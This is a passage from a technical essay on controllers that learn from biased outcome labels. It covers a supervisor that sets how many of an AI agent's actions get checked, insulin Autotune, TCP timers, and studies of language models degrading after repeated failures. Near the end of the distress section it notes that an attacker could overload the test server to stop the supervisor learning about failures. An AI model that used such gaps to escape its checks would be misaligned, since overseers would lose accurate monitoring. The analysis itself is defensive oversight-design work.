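| 30% | 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 1.41 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, two of the four policies broke the limit. In the three tasks where cost rose, reward also rose, for example from 0.19 to 0.29 in BallRun. Judging by reward alone, the noisier labels would have seemed to produce a better policy.

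Most segments in three of the tasks were unsafe, so random flips moved more segments into the "safe" group than out of it. At the strictest cost limit, BallRun had 4,045 safe segments and 15,955 unsafe ones. Flipping 30% of each moves about 1,210 segments out of the safe group and about 4,790 into it, so 63% of the segments labelled safe are really unsafe. In DroneRun, the one task with a safe majority, the same calculation gives 24%, which may be why its cost did not rise steadily. But the share of mislabelled segments can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for BallCircle is 68% and its policy stayed well within the limit.

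When up to 30% of the reward preferences were flipped instead, all four policies stayed within the safety limit. The damage was mainly to reward, which fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in DroneCircle. So the harm depends on what the wrong labels are used for, not only on how many there are.

Gong and colleagues conclude that PreSA consistently outperforms the alternatives when safety labels are noisy, but their figures are less clear. With 30% of the labels flipped in BallRun, a simpler method called Binary Alignment had a cost of 0.13, compared with 1.49 for PreSA, though it also earned somewhat less reward. Binary Alignment had a cost of 4.79 when every label was correct. Wrong labels are unlikely to have made it that much safer, so some of the differences between methods may be due to unstable training. The general rise in PreSA's cost is more credible than any single comparison.

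The experiment also trains each policy only once, whereas a self-updating controller would go on to collect new outcomes using the policy that the wrong labels had produced.

### Correcting the recorded rate

If a and b are known, the bias is easy to remove. Solving the first formula for p gives

p = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, the correction gives (0.722 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.9. The supervisor can apply it to s before computing the shortfall. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

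Even a perfect correction magnifies the noise in s, because it divides by 0.78. The corrected average has a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly twice the 0.07 that correct labels would give. It will also exceed 1 whenever s rises above 0.80, which will happen from time to time. Cutting those values back to 1 removes errors on one side only, which lowers the long-run average by one or two percentage points. The rule would then needlessly add a little to u after a typical repair.

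To estimate a and b, the company can audit a random sample of repairs. An engineer tries to reproduce each original fault, sorts the repairs by their real result, and counts the wrong labels in each group. Suppose the engineer audits 200 repairs and finds 180 real successes, of which the supervisor recorded 36 as failures. The estimate of b is then 36/180 = 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.03.

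The estimate of a is much weaker because it depends on the 20 real failures. If a is really 0.02, the engineer has a two-in-three chance of finding no false successes among them. Finding none is also compatible, at the 95% level, with an a as high as 0.14. This uncertainty matters little while the agent succeeds 90% of the time. But if the true rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and a were 0.14, a supervisor that assumed a = 0 would calculate 0.75 and miss a quarter of the decline.

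The audit estimates p directly, but p may change from week to week while the error rates a and b stay the same for months. As long as a and b do stay the same, their estimates from one audit can be used to correct the record for many updates.

A common shortcut is to audit only the recorded failures, because people investigate those anyway. In the example, 180 of every 278 recorded failures (65%) are really successes. But b is the share of real successes that the supervisor misrecords, so using 0.65 for b would give an impossible corrected success rate of 2.13. The audit also misses false successes, because it excludes recorded successes. An engineer who wants to select repairs by their label has to sample both groups and weight each by its size.

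Even a small error in b can move u a long way. If the audit had estimated b at 0.17, one standard error too low, the corrected rate would be 0.867 instead of 0.9. The rule would add about 0.017 to u per repair, raising it from 0.40 to 0.80 in 24 repairs. If the estimate had been 0.23, the corrected rate would be 0.936, and u would fall to 0.20 in about twelve repairs. Because the rule keeps adding up the shortfall, a small remaining bias eventually moves u to the same value as a large one. A dead zone could prevent this drift, but it would have to be wide enough to cover the uncertainty in b as well as the noise in s.

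The correction breaks down as a + b approaches 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.45, the worst agent has a recorded rate of 0.50 and the best has 0.55. The correction multiplies by 20 to stretch that range back to the full one, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in the fast average to more than 2. At a + b = 1, the label is independent of the result, and no formula can recover p. Above 1, successes are more likely than failures to be recorded as failures. If an auditor estimates the sum as just below 1 when it is just above, the correction will point the wrong way.

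Error rates that depend on the setting cause a different problem. Suppose holding the agent's commands sometimes makes the closing message arrive late, the supervisor records a late message as a failure, and b is half of u. An audit at u = 0.40 would correctly find b = 0.2, and the correction would work as long as u stayed there. If noise raises u to 0.45, b rises to 0.225 and the corrected rate falls to 0.871. The rule then raises u further, which raises b again. At the ceiling, b is 0.4 and the supervisor calculates a success rate of 0.67 for an agent whose true rate is still 0.9. If u had fallen slightly instead, the same process would have driven it down to the floor. The company would need to repeat the audit at several values of u to discover this.

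### A correct result with the wrong cause

A label can also correctly record whether a repair succeeded but give the wrong cause. If a repair times out because the test server is down, but the timeout is recorded as the agent's error, the label of 0 is still correct. An audit that only checks whether the original fault remains would find nothing wrong, and a and b could both be zero.

The cause assigned to a failure matters whenever it determines which setting changes. If the supervisor had a second setting for how long it waits before declaring a timeout, assigning the wrong cause to a genuine failure would change a setting that was fine and leave the one that needed changing. Sharma's test harness produced this type of error when the calm replies came from the agent's default instructions rather than the arousal controller.

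Correcting such errors would require replacing a and b with a table of rates, one for each combination of real and recorded cause. Estimating these rates requires an auditor who can establish the real cause. This is often much harder than checking whether a repair worked, and automated insulin dosing is one example.

### Autotune and the unrecorded meal

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. A pump supplies a small background dose, the basal rate, throughout the day, and extra doses cover meals. An automated system needs two other settings. The insulin sensitivity factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, and the carb ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers.

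OpenAPS is an open-source project whose software runs a fast loop that adjusts an insulin pump in response to a glucose sensor. Autotune is the slow loop, which normally runs every night and changes the basal rates, the sensitivity factor and the carb ratio. Other open-source systems have adopted Autotune, and their documentation gives some further details.

Autotune begins by comparing each change in glucose with the change that insulin alone should have caused. In an example from AndroidAPS Alt Guide's *Autotune*, glucose rises by 2 mg/dL in five minutes, when the active insulin should have lowered it by 3.6. The guide calls the difference of +5.6 the deviation. Its cause can be unclear even when the sensor is perfectly accurate, because the person may have eaten something or the basal rate may be too low.

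Autotune therefore sorts the deviations by presumed cause:

- While the body is still absorbing recorded carbohydrate, deviations count towards the carbohydrate setting.
- A steep unexplained rise, of more than 6 mg/dL between readings, counts as an unannounced meal. So does a period with more active insulin than an hour's basal dose.
- A gentle unexplained rise counts as a basal need.
- A fall while extra insulin is having a substantial effect counts towards the sensitivity factor.

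The category for unannounced meals is meant to stop unrecorded meals from changing the basal rates. According to OpenAPS's *Autotune*, it does this well for most people. But a small or slowly absorbed snack may raise glucose too gently to be placed in that category, and the guide's own example of a basal deviation is a gentle rise after unrecorded carbohydrate.

In a hypothetical case, one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 60 mg/dL, and the basal rate is 0.80 units an hour. An unrecorded snack keeps each of an hour's twelve readings 5 mg/dL above expectation, a total of 60. Autotune treats this as a shortfall of one unit of basal insulin. It adds 20% of this, or 0.2 units, spread over the three preceding hours because insulin takes time to act. Each of those hourly rates rises by 0.067 units, or about 8%. If the same snack goes unrecorded every day, the rates reach a limit of 0.96,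 20% above the original, on the third night. On a day without the snack, the person doesn't need the extra insulin. The fast loop may reduce delivery once glucose starts to fall, but it starts from a rate that is too high.

Autotune can also move data out of the unannounced-meal category after the first sorting. If that category holds more than twice as many deviations as the basal one, the lower half goes to basal and the upper half to the sensitivity factor. The rationale is that so many apparent meals probably mean the settings are badly wrong. OpenAPS describes rare users whose basal rates are so far below their needs that the software classifies every insulin shortage as a meal. However, someone who rarely records meals would produce the same pattern, and the rule would then remove the protection against real meals changing these settings when that person most needs it.

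The version in AAPS, another open-source system, goes further. According to AAPS's *How to use Autotune plugin (dev only)*, if the software detects at least an hour of carbohydrate absorption in a day, it counts all of that day's unannounced meals as basal, whatever the user has chosen in the settings. Recording breakfast but forgetting dinner is enough to trigger this. The documentation warns that it can raise basal rates much more than necessary. A user called Philoul reported the same fault on OpenAPS's public issue list on 9 June 2022. The title of the report, issue 1431, attributes a large increase in basal rates to the software always treating unannounced meals as basal. The report doesn't show how common the problem is.

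Failing to record sugar taken to treat low glucose is more dangerous than failing to record a daily snack. Suppose a person's basal rate is already too high, their glucose drops, and they eat something sweet without recording it. Their glucose then rises faster than the insulin predicts. If Autotune counts the rise as a basal need, it raises the rate in the hours before, which makes another low and another unrecorded treatment more likely. OpenAPS calls this an "amplifying cycle" in a safety warning about the option that counts all unannounced meals as basal. With the daily snack, the increases in the basal rate shrink as the extra insulin comes to cover the food. With the treated low, Autotune raises a rate it should lower, so each update leads to more of the glucose rises that prompted it.

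### How far the limits contain the error

OpenAPS describes Autotune as making a fraction of the change calculated from the data, 20% for basal rates and 10% for the sensitivity factor and the carbohydrate setting. (The Alt Guide gives 20% for all of them.) iAPS's *Autotune*, the documentation of a related app, instead describes a maximum change per run of 20% of the current basal rate and 10% of the current value for the other two settings. If the basal rate calculated from the data were three times the current one, the first rule would raise the rate by 40%, while the second would limit the increase to 20%.

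Even a strict maximum of 20% per run compounds, like the steps in Sortify's penalty weights. A rate that starts at 1.00 can rise to 1.20, 1.44, 1.73 and 2.07, more than doubling in four runs. At 10% per run, doubling takes eight runs. OpenAPS and iAPS therefore also limit how far a value can move from a reference in total. In OpenAPS's example configuration, a tuned value must stay between 0.7 and 1.2 times the value stored in the pump, so a single 20% increase from the stored value reaches the upper limit.

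The range limits total change only while its reference stays fixed. iAPS suggests that users review the tuned values after a few weeks and copy them into their profile, which becomes Autotune's new starting point. Four rounds of tuning to the limit and copying would again raise a rate from 1.00 to 2.07, although this would take months and a person would approve each round. AAPS has an optional setting that updates and activates the profile automatically after each run. If the range is measured from that profile, each run can change the values by the full limit again. The AAPS documentation tells users to turn this setting on only after they have checked the results by hand and the changes have become very small.

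Human review helps if the reviewer has information that the software lacked. A reviewer who remembers the evening snacks will see why the evening rates have risen, but one who looks only at the meal log will probably agree with Autotune, since both are relying on the same incomplete record. OpenAPS suggests using repeated recommendations beyond the limit to judge whether the underlying pump settings should change, but these recommendations could equally result from meals missing from the log.

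Using more days of data solves only part of the problem. OpenAPS contrasts Autotune with a faster feature that uses 24 hours of data and can't distinguish a wrong basal rate from a wrong sensitivity factor. Several weeks of data make them easier to distinguish and reduce the effect of one forgotten snack. But if someone habitually doesn't record snacks, a month of data is as biased as a day. The method of averaging also makes some difference, because Autotune adjusts the sensitivity factor using a median, which a few misclassified readings can hardly move, but adjusts the basal rates using hourly totals, in which every misclassified reading counts in full.

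Discarding doubtful data can also distort the update. When meals dominate an hour, Autotune may have no basal readings for it. It then sets the new rate to 80% of the current rate plus 10% of the rate from each of the nearest tuned hours before and after. Repeated over many nights, this turns the rate into an average of its neighbours. If the person needs a different basal rate at mealtimes, the difference ends up in the carb ratio, and the Alt Guide warns that the resulting ratio could be dangerous at other times of day. AutotuneWeb, an online version, shows how many days of real data it used for each hourly rate and how many days it filled in from neighbouring hours.

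When users of an automated system don't log carbohydrate, OpenAPS's *Understanding autotune* also limits which results count. It excludes the carb ratio entirely, accepts basal rates only overnight and away from usual mealtimes, and treats the sensitivity factor with some caution. This is sensible because unlogged meals don't distort every setting equally, but it depends on someone knowing what is missing.

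These documents explain how Autotune works, but they don't measure how well it works or how often unrecorded meals bias its updates. Diabettech's *Autotune*, a blog review, covers two months of basal rates from the writer's own device, which is too little data to answer either question.

Other researchers have tried to depend less on the meal record. Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, developed a method that detects wrong basal rates without meal data and tested it on past records. It does not yet recommend new rates. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (2025), a randomized trial with people who inject insulin, did use meal data. Each week its algorithm fitted a model of the person's glucose and blended the newly calculated doses with the old ones, based on how well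 the model fitted the data and how certain the new values were. A week of erratic, unrecorded meals should fit badly and so change the doses less. But an unrecorded snack at the same time every day might fit very well, with its effect attributed to the wrong setting.

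## Outcomes gathered under distress

How far correctly labelled outcomes mislead the supervisor depends on how many of them come from distress. Suppose every label in the record is right, and the agent succeeds at 90% of its repairs in ordinary operation but at only 40% when the test server is overloaded. If 30% of the recorded outcomes come from overloaded periods, the average settles around

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

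An audit would find no wrong labels, but 75% is not the agent's success rate in either state. Because that figure is 0.15 below the target, the rule raises u by the largest step allowed each time, from 0.40 to 0.80 in eight repairs. The supervisor then holds 80% of the agent's actions even on ordinary repairs, where the agent was already meeting its target.

The size of the bias is the share of records that come from distress times the drop in success rate, here 0.3 × 0.5. The share of records can exceed the share of time spent in distress, because an agent that retries failed repairs adds records faster when things go wrong. If it makes four attempts during an overload in the time it would normally take to make one, overloads that last only 10% of the time produce about 30% of the records.

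Distress also tends to come in blocks. Over ten overloaded repairs in a row, the expected value of s falls from 0.90 to 0.57. If s follows that path, u reaches 0.80 at the ninth repair. The formula keeps pushing u upwards while s recovers, as it does after a single failure. Unless the extra checking improves the repairs, u falls only when a lucky run of successes takes s above 0.90.

### The TCP retransmission timer

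Network engineers dealt with a version of this problem in the 1980s, and their solution is still part of TCP, the protocol that many internet programs use to send data reliably. A TCP sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If a packet isn't acknowledged before a timer expires, the sender resends it. Too short a timeout makes the sender repeat packets that were only slow, which adds traffic to a network that may already be overloaded, while too long a timeout leaves the connection idle after every real loss.

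The timeout is a setting, and the sender updates it from measured round-trip times, the intervals between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, give the standard formulas. For each new measurement R, the sender computes

new deviation = 3/4 × old deviation + 1/4 × |old average − R|

new average = 7/8 × old average + 1/8 × R

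timeout = new average + 4 × new deviation

The timeout starts at 1 second. The first measurement, R, becomes the average, and R/2 becomes the deviation. The standard sets a minimum timeout of 1 second and permits a maximum, which must be at least 60 seconds.

If the average is 1 second and the deviation is 0.1, the timeout is 1.4 seconds. A reply that takes 1.3 seconds raises the average to 1.04, the deviation to 0.15 and the timeout to 1.64. One slow reply therefore raises the average by 4% but the timeout by 17%.

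Earlier versions had no deviation term, and the usual advice was to set the timeout to twice the average. Jacobson and Karels calculated in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that this timeout could cope with network loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders responded to rising load by resending packets that were only delayed. Jacobson and Karels began their investigation after October 1986, when the data rate between two Berkeley sites 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. They traced much of the trouble to the senders' software.

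### Which copy arrived?

Bad conditions also make the measurements unreliable. An acknowledgement identifies the data that arrived, but not which copy of it. When the sender has transmitted a packet twice, it cannot determine whether to time the reply from the first copy or the second. The table shows two cases with a timeout of 2 seconds.

| | True round trip | Timed from first copy | Timed from second copy |
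|---|---|---|---|
| The network loses the first copy | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| The first copy is only slow | 2.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.1 s |

Timing from the first copy overestimates the round-trip time after a real loss, because the measurement includes the wait for the timer. The higher average then lengthens the timeout, which adds more to the next such measurement. With a weight of 1/8 on each new measurement and a timeout of twice the average that doubles every time it expires, the average settles a third too high if the network loses 10% of transmissions at random. If it loses 25%, the average grows without limit. In *A New TCP Retransmission Algorithm*, Phil Karn (1987) described such runaway averages on amateur packet radio, where losses of 25% or more were common. One reply to his post reported runaway averages on some systems at loss rates below 10%.

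Timing from the latest copy gives too low a value when the first copy was slow rather than lost. An acknowledgement that arrives after the timeout usually does so soon afterwards, so the measurement is close to zero. This lowers the average and shortens the timeout, so more acknowledgements arrive too late. If the round trip is steady but longer than the timeout, the same constants bring the average down to a third of the true round-trip time. The timeout is then two-thirds of the round trip, and the sender transmits every packet twice for as long as the connection lasts.

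### Karn's rule and the deadlock

Under Karn's rule, the sender ignores any measurement from a packet it has transmitted more than once. Paxson and colleagues require this, but the rule can fail badly without a further provision.

Suppose a link breaks and traffic moves to a slower route, raising the round trip from 1 second to 10 while the timeout is 2. The sender now repeats every packet before the acknowledgement can return. Every measurement is ambiguous, so the sender discards them all. The average stays at 1 second, and the timeout keeps going back to 2 seconds for each new packet. Karn and Partridge, in *Improving Round-Trip Time Estimates in Reliable Transport Protocols*, consider such a jump unlikely when the timeout is well chosen, but disastrous when it happens.

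To break the deadlock, Karn's rule also has the sender double the timeout whenever it expires and keep the longer value for the next packet. The sender goes back to the calculated timeout only when an acknowledgement arrives for a packet it sent only once. In the example, the first packet's timer runs for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and the acknowledgement arrives during the third wait. The second packet starts with a timeout of 8 seconds, which is still too short, so it doubles to 16. The third packet starts with 16 seconds, its acknowledgement arrives after 10, and the sender gets a clean measurement.

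Geof Cooper raised this jump from 1 second to 10 as an objection in his reply to Karn's post. One clean measurement raises the average only to (7 × 1 + 10) / 8 = 2.125 seconds. The timeout is twice the average, so the sender goes back to 4.25 seconds and starts repeating packets again. Cooper was right about this oscillation, but it ends. If the sender has one packet in transit at a time, then after twelve packets, five of which gave clean measurements, the calculated timeout exceeds 10 seconds. Karn and Partridge show that with these constants six clean measurements are enough, however large the jump. The deviation term speeds up recovery. With an average of 1 second and a deviation of 0.25, the timeout is again 2 seconds, but a single clean measurement of 10 seconds raises it to 11.9.

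The rule works because a timeout makes the sender more cautious straight away without changing its estimate of the average delay. Karn and Partridge report that this estimate stayed stable on packet radio even when losses exceeded 50%, and changed only when the real delay did. They give no figures for this, though the rule's later place in the standard suggests that other engineers also found it reliable.

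Karn rejected the simpler solution of capping the round-trip estimate at 30 or 60 seconds. He argued that real delays would eventually exceed any fixed cap, and that senders would then add needless traffic to an already congested network.

### Better labels

A later extension to TCP removes the timing ambiguity by labelling each copy of a packet with a timestamp. The sender writes its clock reading into every packet, and the receiver copies a reading into the acknowledgement (Borman, 2014, *TCP Extensions for High Performance*). The sender subtracts that reading from the current time to get the round-trip time, even for a packet it has sent twice. Paxson and colleagues therefore allow measurements from repeated packets only when timestamps are used.

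The receiver may have received several readings and must still return the right one. When a repeated packet fills a gap in the data, the receiver must return the reading from that packet, because an older one would include the wait for the timer and inflate the average. While the gap is still open, the receiver deliberately returns an older reading, since the network is probably congested and a high estimate is safer than a low one. Scheffenegger (2011), in *RTTM + timestamps*, points out that under this convention it is impossible to distinguish a repeated packet from a delayed original while an earlier gap remains, so the cause of the delay can remain unknown even though the timing is safe.

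Timestamps also allow many more measurements, so old ones fade from the average sooner. The weight of 1/8 is meant for at most one measurement per round trip, which gives a half-life of about five round trips. With ten measurements per round trip, the half-life falls to half a round trip. Borman warns that the average then loses the path's history too soon and the sender may resend more packets needlessly. The supervisor has the same problem when an agent retries quickly during an outage, because outcomes from a few bad minutes can displace most of a week's ordinary outcomes from the average.

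Even a perfect measurement of a packet's travel time reflects only the network conditions during that trip. This works for TCP because the timeout should follow the current state of the network. But the company wants u to suit ordinary repairs, so correct labels alone don't solve the supervisor's problem.

### Repeated failures in one episode

A language-model agent's own failures can also affect what it does next, because its earlier attempts stay in the conversation and the model produces each new reply from that whole conversation.

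Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models number puzzles with no permitted solution and rejected every answer. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration, and a score of 5 or more counted as high. The scores describe wording, and the study takes no position on whether the models feel anything. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the mean score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

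Soligo and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with a note that they had been omitted, but kept the rejections. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies had high scores, compared with about 80% when the model's own replies were visible. In another version, they kept the replies but replaced each rejection with a neutral prompt such as "Continue", and the scores stayed flat. So the rejections started the rise, and the model's earlier replies made it much larger.

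Extra training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of high scores from 35% to 0.3% across the main tests. But the training was much better at preventing frustration than at getting the model out of it. When the researchers had the retrained model continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations still scored high.

This study can't show how much an agent's success rate falls, because the puzzles were unsolvable. The pattern was also largely confined to Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that changing emotion-related activity inside a model affects its accuracy, and that the effects accumulate over an agent's steps. However, they induced those states directly rather than through failure.

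*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about accuracy. Models had to look up a number on each turn and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and tested whether it did the next addition correctly. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Removing the history reduced this effect. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect.

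*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports how planting wrong answers to a question affects a model's next answer to it. In three small open models, one planted answer reduced accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%. When seven models were tested on graduate-level science questions with five planted answers, 65% to 94% of their wrong answers repeated the planted one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost accuracy on spatial puzzles, even with some room to think. Thinking may therefore protect a model less against earlier wrong answers to the same question than against errors on earlier steps. An agent that retries a repair has earlier wrong answers to the same question in its context.

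The task matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from one of the families that Sinha and colleagues tested kept an accurate written counter when each turn only added 1.

The supervisor therefore shouldn't treat later attempts in an episode as independent evidence. Suppose the agent tries the same repair five times in one conversation and fails every time. If the supervisor records five zeros, s falls from 0.90 to 0.53 and u rises from 0.40 to 0.645. If it records one zero for the whole episode, u rises only to 0.445.

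If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its failures are independent, the probability of five failures in a row is 1 in 100,000, so such a run would be almost conclusive evidence that the agent had deteriorated. But if each failure leaves an 80% chance that the next attempt also fails, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24, and a busy agent will produce such a run fairly often without having changed.

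The company can avoid this by recording one outcome per episode, but it must choose which one. The first attempt shows how the agent performs before its own failures can affect it. The final result shows whether the company got its repair, but a success on the fifth attempt counts the same as a success on the first. Starting a new conversation for each retry removes the influence of earlier replies, but the attempts still aren't independent, because the agent will probably fail every time if the fault is too hard for it.

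### Four ways to treat distress outcomes

Suppose the supervisor has a distress detector, such as a check on the test server's response time, which flags each outcome recorded during an overload. It could then do one of four things:

- exclude flagged outcomes from s;
- give them half the usual weight;
- keep a separate average and a separate u for each state;
- freeze s and hold u at a cautious default, say 0.60, until an unflagged outcome arrives.

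The table shows where the average used for ordinary repairs settles when 30% of outcomes come from distress, first with a perfect detector and then with one that misses a fifth of the distress outcomes. The last column covers the case where the overload becomes permanent and the detector keeps flagging it.

| | Perfect detector | Misses a fifth | Overload becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 0.90 | 0.86 | s stays at 0.90 |
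| Half weight | 0.81 | 0.80 | s falls to 0.40, at half speed |
| Separate averages | 0.90 | 0.86 | The distress average settles at 0.40 |
| Cautious default | 0.90 | 0.86 | s stays at 0.90, u at 0.60 |

Giving distress outcomes less weight does little for this supervisor. At half weight, the shortfall of about 0.09 still takes u from 0.40 to 0.80 in ten repairs, compared with eight at full weight. Even at a tenth of the usual weight, u reaches 0.80 in about forty repairs. Lower weights suit a system like TCP better, because its timeout depends on the current average and not on an accumulated sum of shortfalls. Another reply to Karn's post proposed counting ambiguous measurements at perhaps half weight if they raised the average and at full weight if they lowered it.

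Separate averages keep the most information. The ordinary average stays at 0.90 and ordinary repairs keep their u of 0.40, while the second average measures how well the agent does during overloads. But an average for a rare state updates slowly. If one repair in fifty happens during an overload, an average with λ = 0.1 has a half-life of about 330 total repairs. The target of 0.90 may also be out of reach on an overloaded server, so the company should either lower the target for that state or set a fixed u for it by hand.

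A cautious default needs no data about the distress state, so it is useful when overloads are rare or differ from one another, but someone has to know which direction is cautious. For TCP, waiting longer is cautious because it reduces traffic on a crowded network. More checking is cautious if the agent might do damage, but it could prolong an overload if the checks run on the same server.

### When distress is the new normal

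Suppose the company moves permanently to a slower test server and the detector flags every outcome from then on. If the supervisor excludes these outcomes, s stays at 0.90 and u at 0.40 even though the agent's success rate remains at 0.4, which is the deadlock that Karn's rule had to avoid.

A cautious default only partly solves the problem. In TCP, the longer timeout gives the acknowledgement time to return, which makes a clean measurement possible. But raising u to 0.60 does not speed up the server, so an unflagged outcome may never come. The company would pay for the extra checks indefinitely, and 60% might still be too little.

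The supervisor can get the missing information by running a probe, a repair that an engineer has confirmed is correct. If the probe fails, the server is at fault. If the probe passes while the agent's repairs keep failing, either the detector is wrong or the agent has deteriorated. The company should also limit how long the supervisor can ignore new data. For example, after fifty flagged outcomes in a row, the supervisor could alert an engineer, who would decide whether the overload had become normal.

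If it has, the old average is of little use. Paxson and colleagues allow a TCP sender that has doubled its timeout several times to discard the average and deviation, which are probably wrong by then, and start again from the next measurement. In the earlier example, a first measurement of 10 seconds would give an average of 10, a deviation of 5 and a timeout of 30. That is long, but the sender immediately stops repeating packets, and the timeout shrinks as more measurements arrive. The supervisor can't restart from a single outcome, because s would become either 0 or 1. It would do better to hold u at a cautious value until it had about twenty new outcomes, and then start from their plain average.

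### When the detector is wrong

Missed distress is less harmful if the rule has a dead zone. When the detector misses a fifth of the overloaded repairs, the average of 0.86 takes u to its ceiling in about 21 repairs without a dead zone. A rule with a dead zone of 0.07 would ignore the shortfall of 0.04 most of the time.

False alarms unrelated to the result leave the supervisor with less data but do no lasting harm to the average. They are dangerous when the detector treats failure as a sign of distress, for example by flagging any repair that times out. Suppose it wrongly flags half of the ordinary failures and the supervisor excludes them. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 then has an average of 0.9 / 0.95 = 0.947, and u falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in nine repairs. If the detector flagged three-quarters of the failures, an agent whose true rate had dropped to 0.7 would average 0.90 and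 appear to be on target.

The detector should therefore rely on signs other than the agent's results, such as the server's response time or the length of its queue. It also has to keep working during distress. Karn and Partridge discuss methods that recognise repeated packets by comparing several packets sent at about the same time. These methods tend to fail during congestion, because most senders then cut back to one packet at a time, leaving nothing to compare. A detector that compares agents working in parallel would have the same problem if an overload left only one of them running.

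With separate averages, each wrong flag puts an outcome in the wrong average, so both can become biased. A false alarm does less harm with a cautious default, because it only makes the supervisor check 60% of actions instead of 40% until the next unflagged outcome. But if alarms are frequent, s rarely updates, and the default becomes the normal setting even though nobody chose it as such.

An attacker could exploit exclusion by overloading the test server, which would stop the supervisor from learning about failures and keep u at its ordinary value for as long as the attack lasted. If the supervisor also holds u at 0.60 during distress, the same attack leads to more checking. TCP has a similar safeguard. Paxson and colleagues note that an attacker who forges early acknowledgements can push the timeout down to an unsafe value, but the sender still doubles the timeout whenever the network actually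 loses a packet.

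## When the controller causes the outcomes it learns from

So far, the overloads on the test server have come from outside the supervisor. The supervisor could also cause them if its checks ran on the same server as the agent's repairs. A few failed repairs would then lead to more checks, the checks would slow the server, and more repairs would time out. Every label could be correct, but the supervisor would be measuring failures it had partly caused and responding to them with more checks.

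### How feedback enlarges a shortfall

Let g be the shortfall in measured success, and d0 the share of outcomes that would come from distress anyway. Suppose the supervisor's response to the shortfall adds k × g to that share, so that it becomes

d0 + k × g

If distress lowers the success rate by Δ and the agent otherwise meets its target, the shortfall is this share times Δ:

g = Δ × (d0 + k × g)

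Solving for g gives

g = d0 × Δ / (1 − k × Δ)

The agent succeeds at 90% of its repairs in ordinary operation and 40% during an overload, so Δ is 0.5. With d0 = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| k | Shortfall g | Share of outcomes from distress | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0.05 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.40 |
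| 2 | no finite solution | – | – |

With k = 1, the original shortfall of 0.05 adds five percentage points to the share of distressed outcomes. That lowers success by another 0.025, which adds more distress, and so on. Each round is half the size of the one before, and the total shortfall is 0.10. With k = 2, every round is as large as the first, so the total grows without limit. The share of distressed outcomes can't exceed 100%, which it already reaches at k = 1.8. Above k = 2, the formula gives a negative shortfall, which isn't a state the system could settle into.

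When the feedback is this strong, only the limits stop the slide. Once u reaches 0.80, a larger shortfall can't produce any more checks.

The supervisor depends on its limits even when the feedback is weak, because it accumulates shortfalls, while the formula assumes that the amount of checking depends only on the current shortfall. Suppose each ten-percentage-point increase in u adds five points to the share of distressed outcomes. As u rises from 0.40 to 0.80, that share rises from 10% to 30%, and measured success falls from 0.85 to 0.75. An agent's measured success would also be 0.75 if 30% of its outcomes came from overloads the supervisor did not cause.

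Excluding distressed outcomes from the average would keep u from rising, but it would also remove the evidence that the checks are causing overloads. A supervisor that excludes them should at least keep counting them. Even then, a log in which overloads and high values of u appear together is hard to interpret, because the supervisor raises u after failures and the two would appear together even if the checks were harmless.

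### A governor that blocks recovery

Ziegler avoided this ambiguity by building the harm into the experiment. An agent has to find and summarize a file in a small set of folders, but its instructions contain a mistake, such as the wrong filename. A supervising program, the governor, steers the agent towards searching the folders and blocks it from repeating failed actions. The governor's intensity is 0 in normal operation, 0.75 after a failed call, and up to 0.99 in its other states.

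Whenever the intensity rises, the experiment may make the agent's next call fail. With a cost scale c, the probability is

probability of an induced failure = min(1, c × (rise in intensity)²)

Raising the intensity from 0 to 0.75 causes a failure 56% of the time at c = 1 and every time at c = 2. Lowering the intensity never causes a failure.

The induced failure is temporary, but the governor records it against the action the agent was trying to take. When the agent tries again, the governor treats the retry as a repeated mistake and blocks it. A blocked action never runs, so the history stays the same and the governor can block the next attempt too. Ziegler calls this a block storm, and it can use up all the agent's remaining steps even though the intensity has stopped rising.

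The proposed remedy is for the governor to back off when it has been causing failures. It keeps an average, r, of induced failures and updates it after every call that runs:

new r = 0.7 × old r + 0.3 × (1 for an induced failure, otherwise 0)

probability that the governor acts = 1 − min(1, strength × r)

At a back-off strength of 3, a single induced failure raises r from 0 to 0.3, and the governor then acts with only 10% probability. One clean call brings the probability back up to 37%, and a second brings it to 56%. Whenever the governor doesn't act, the agent can retry the action the governor would have blocked.

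Ziegler ran 576 episodes with Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The episodes covered six tasks, three cost scales and four versions of the governor, with eight repeats of each combination. Each success rate in the table therefore comes from 48 episodes.

| Version of the governor | No cost | Cost scale 1 | Cost scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No back-off | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Back-off, strength 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
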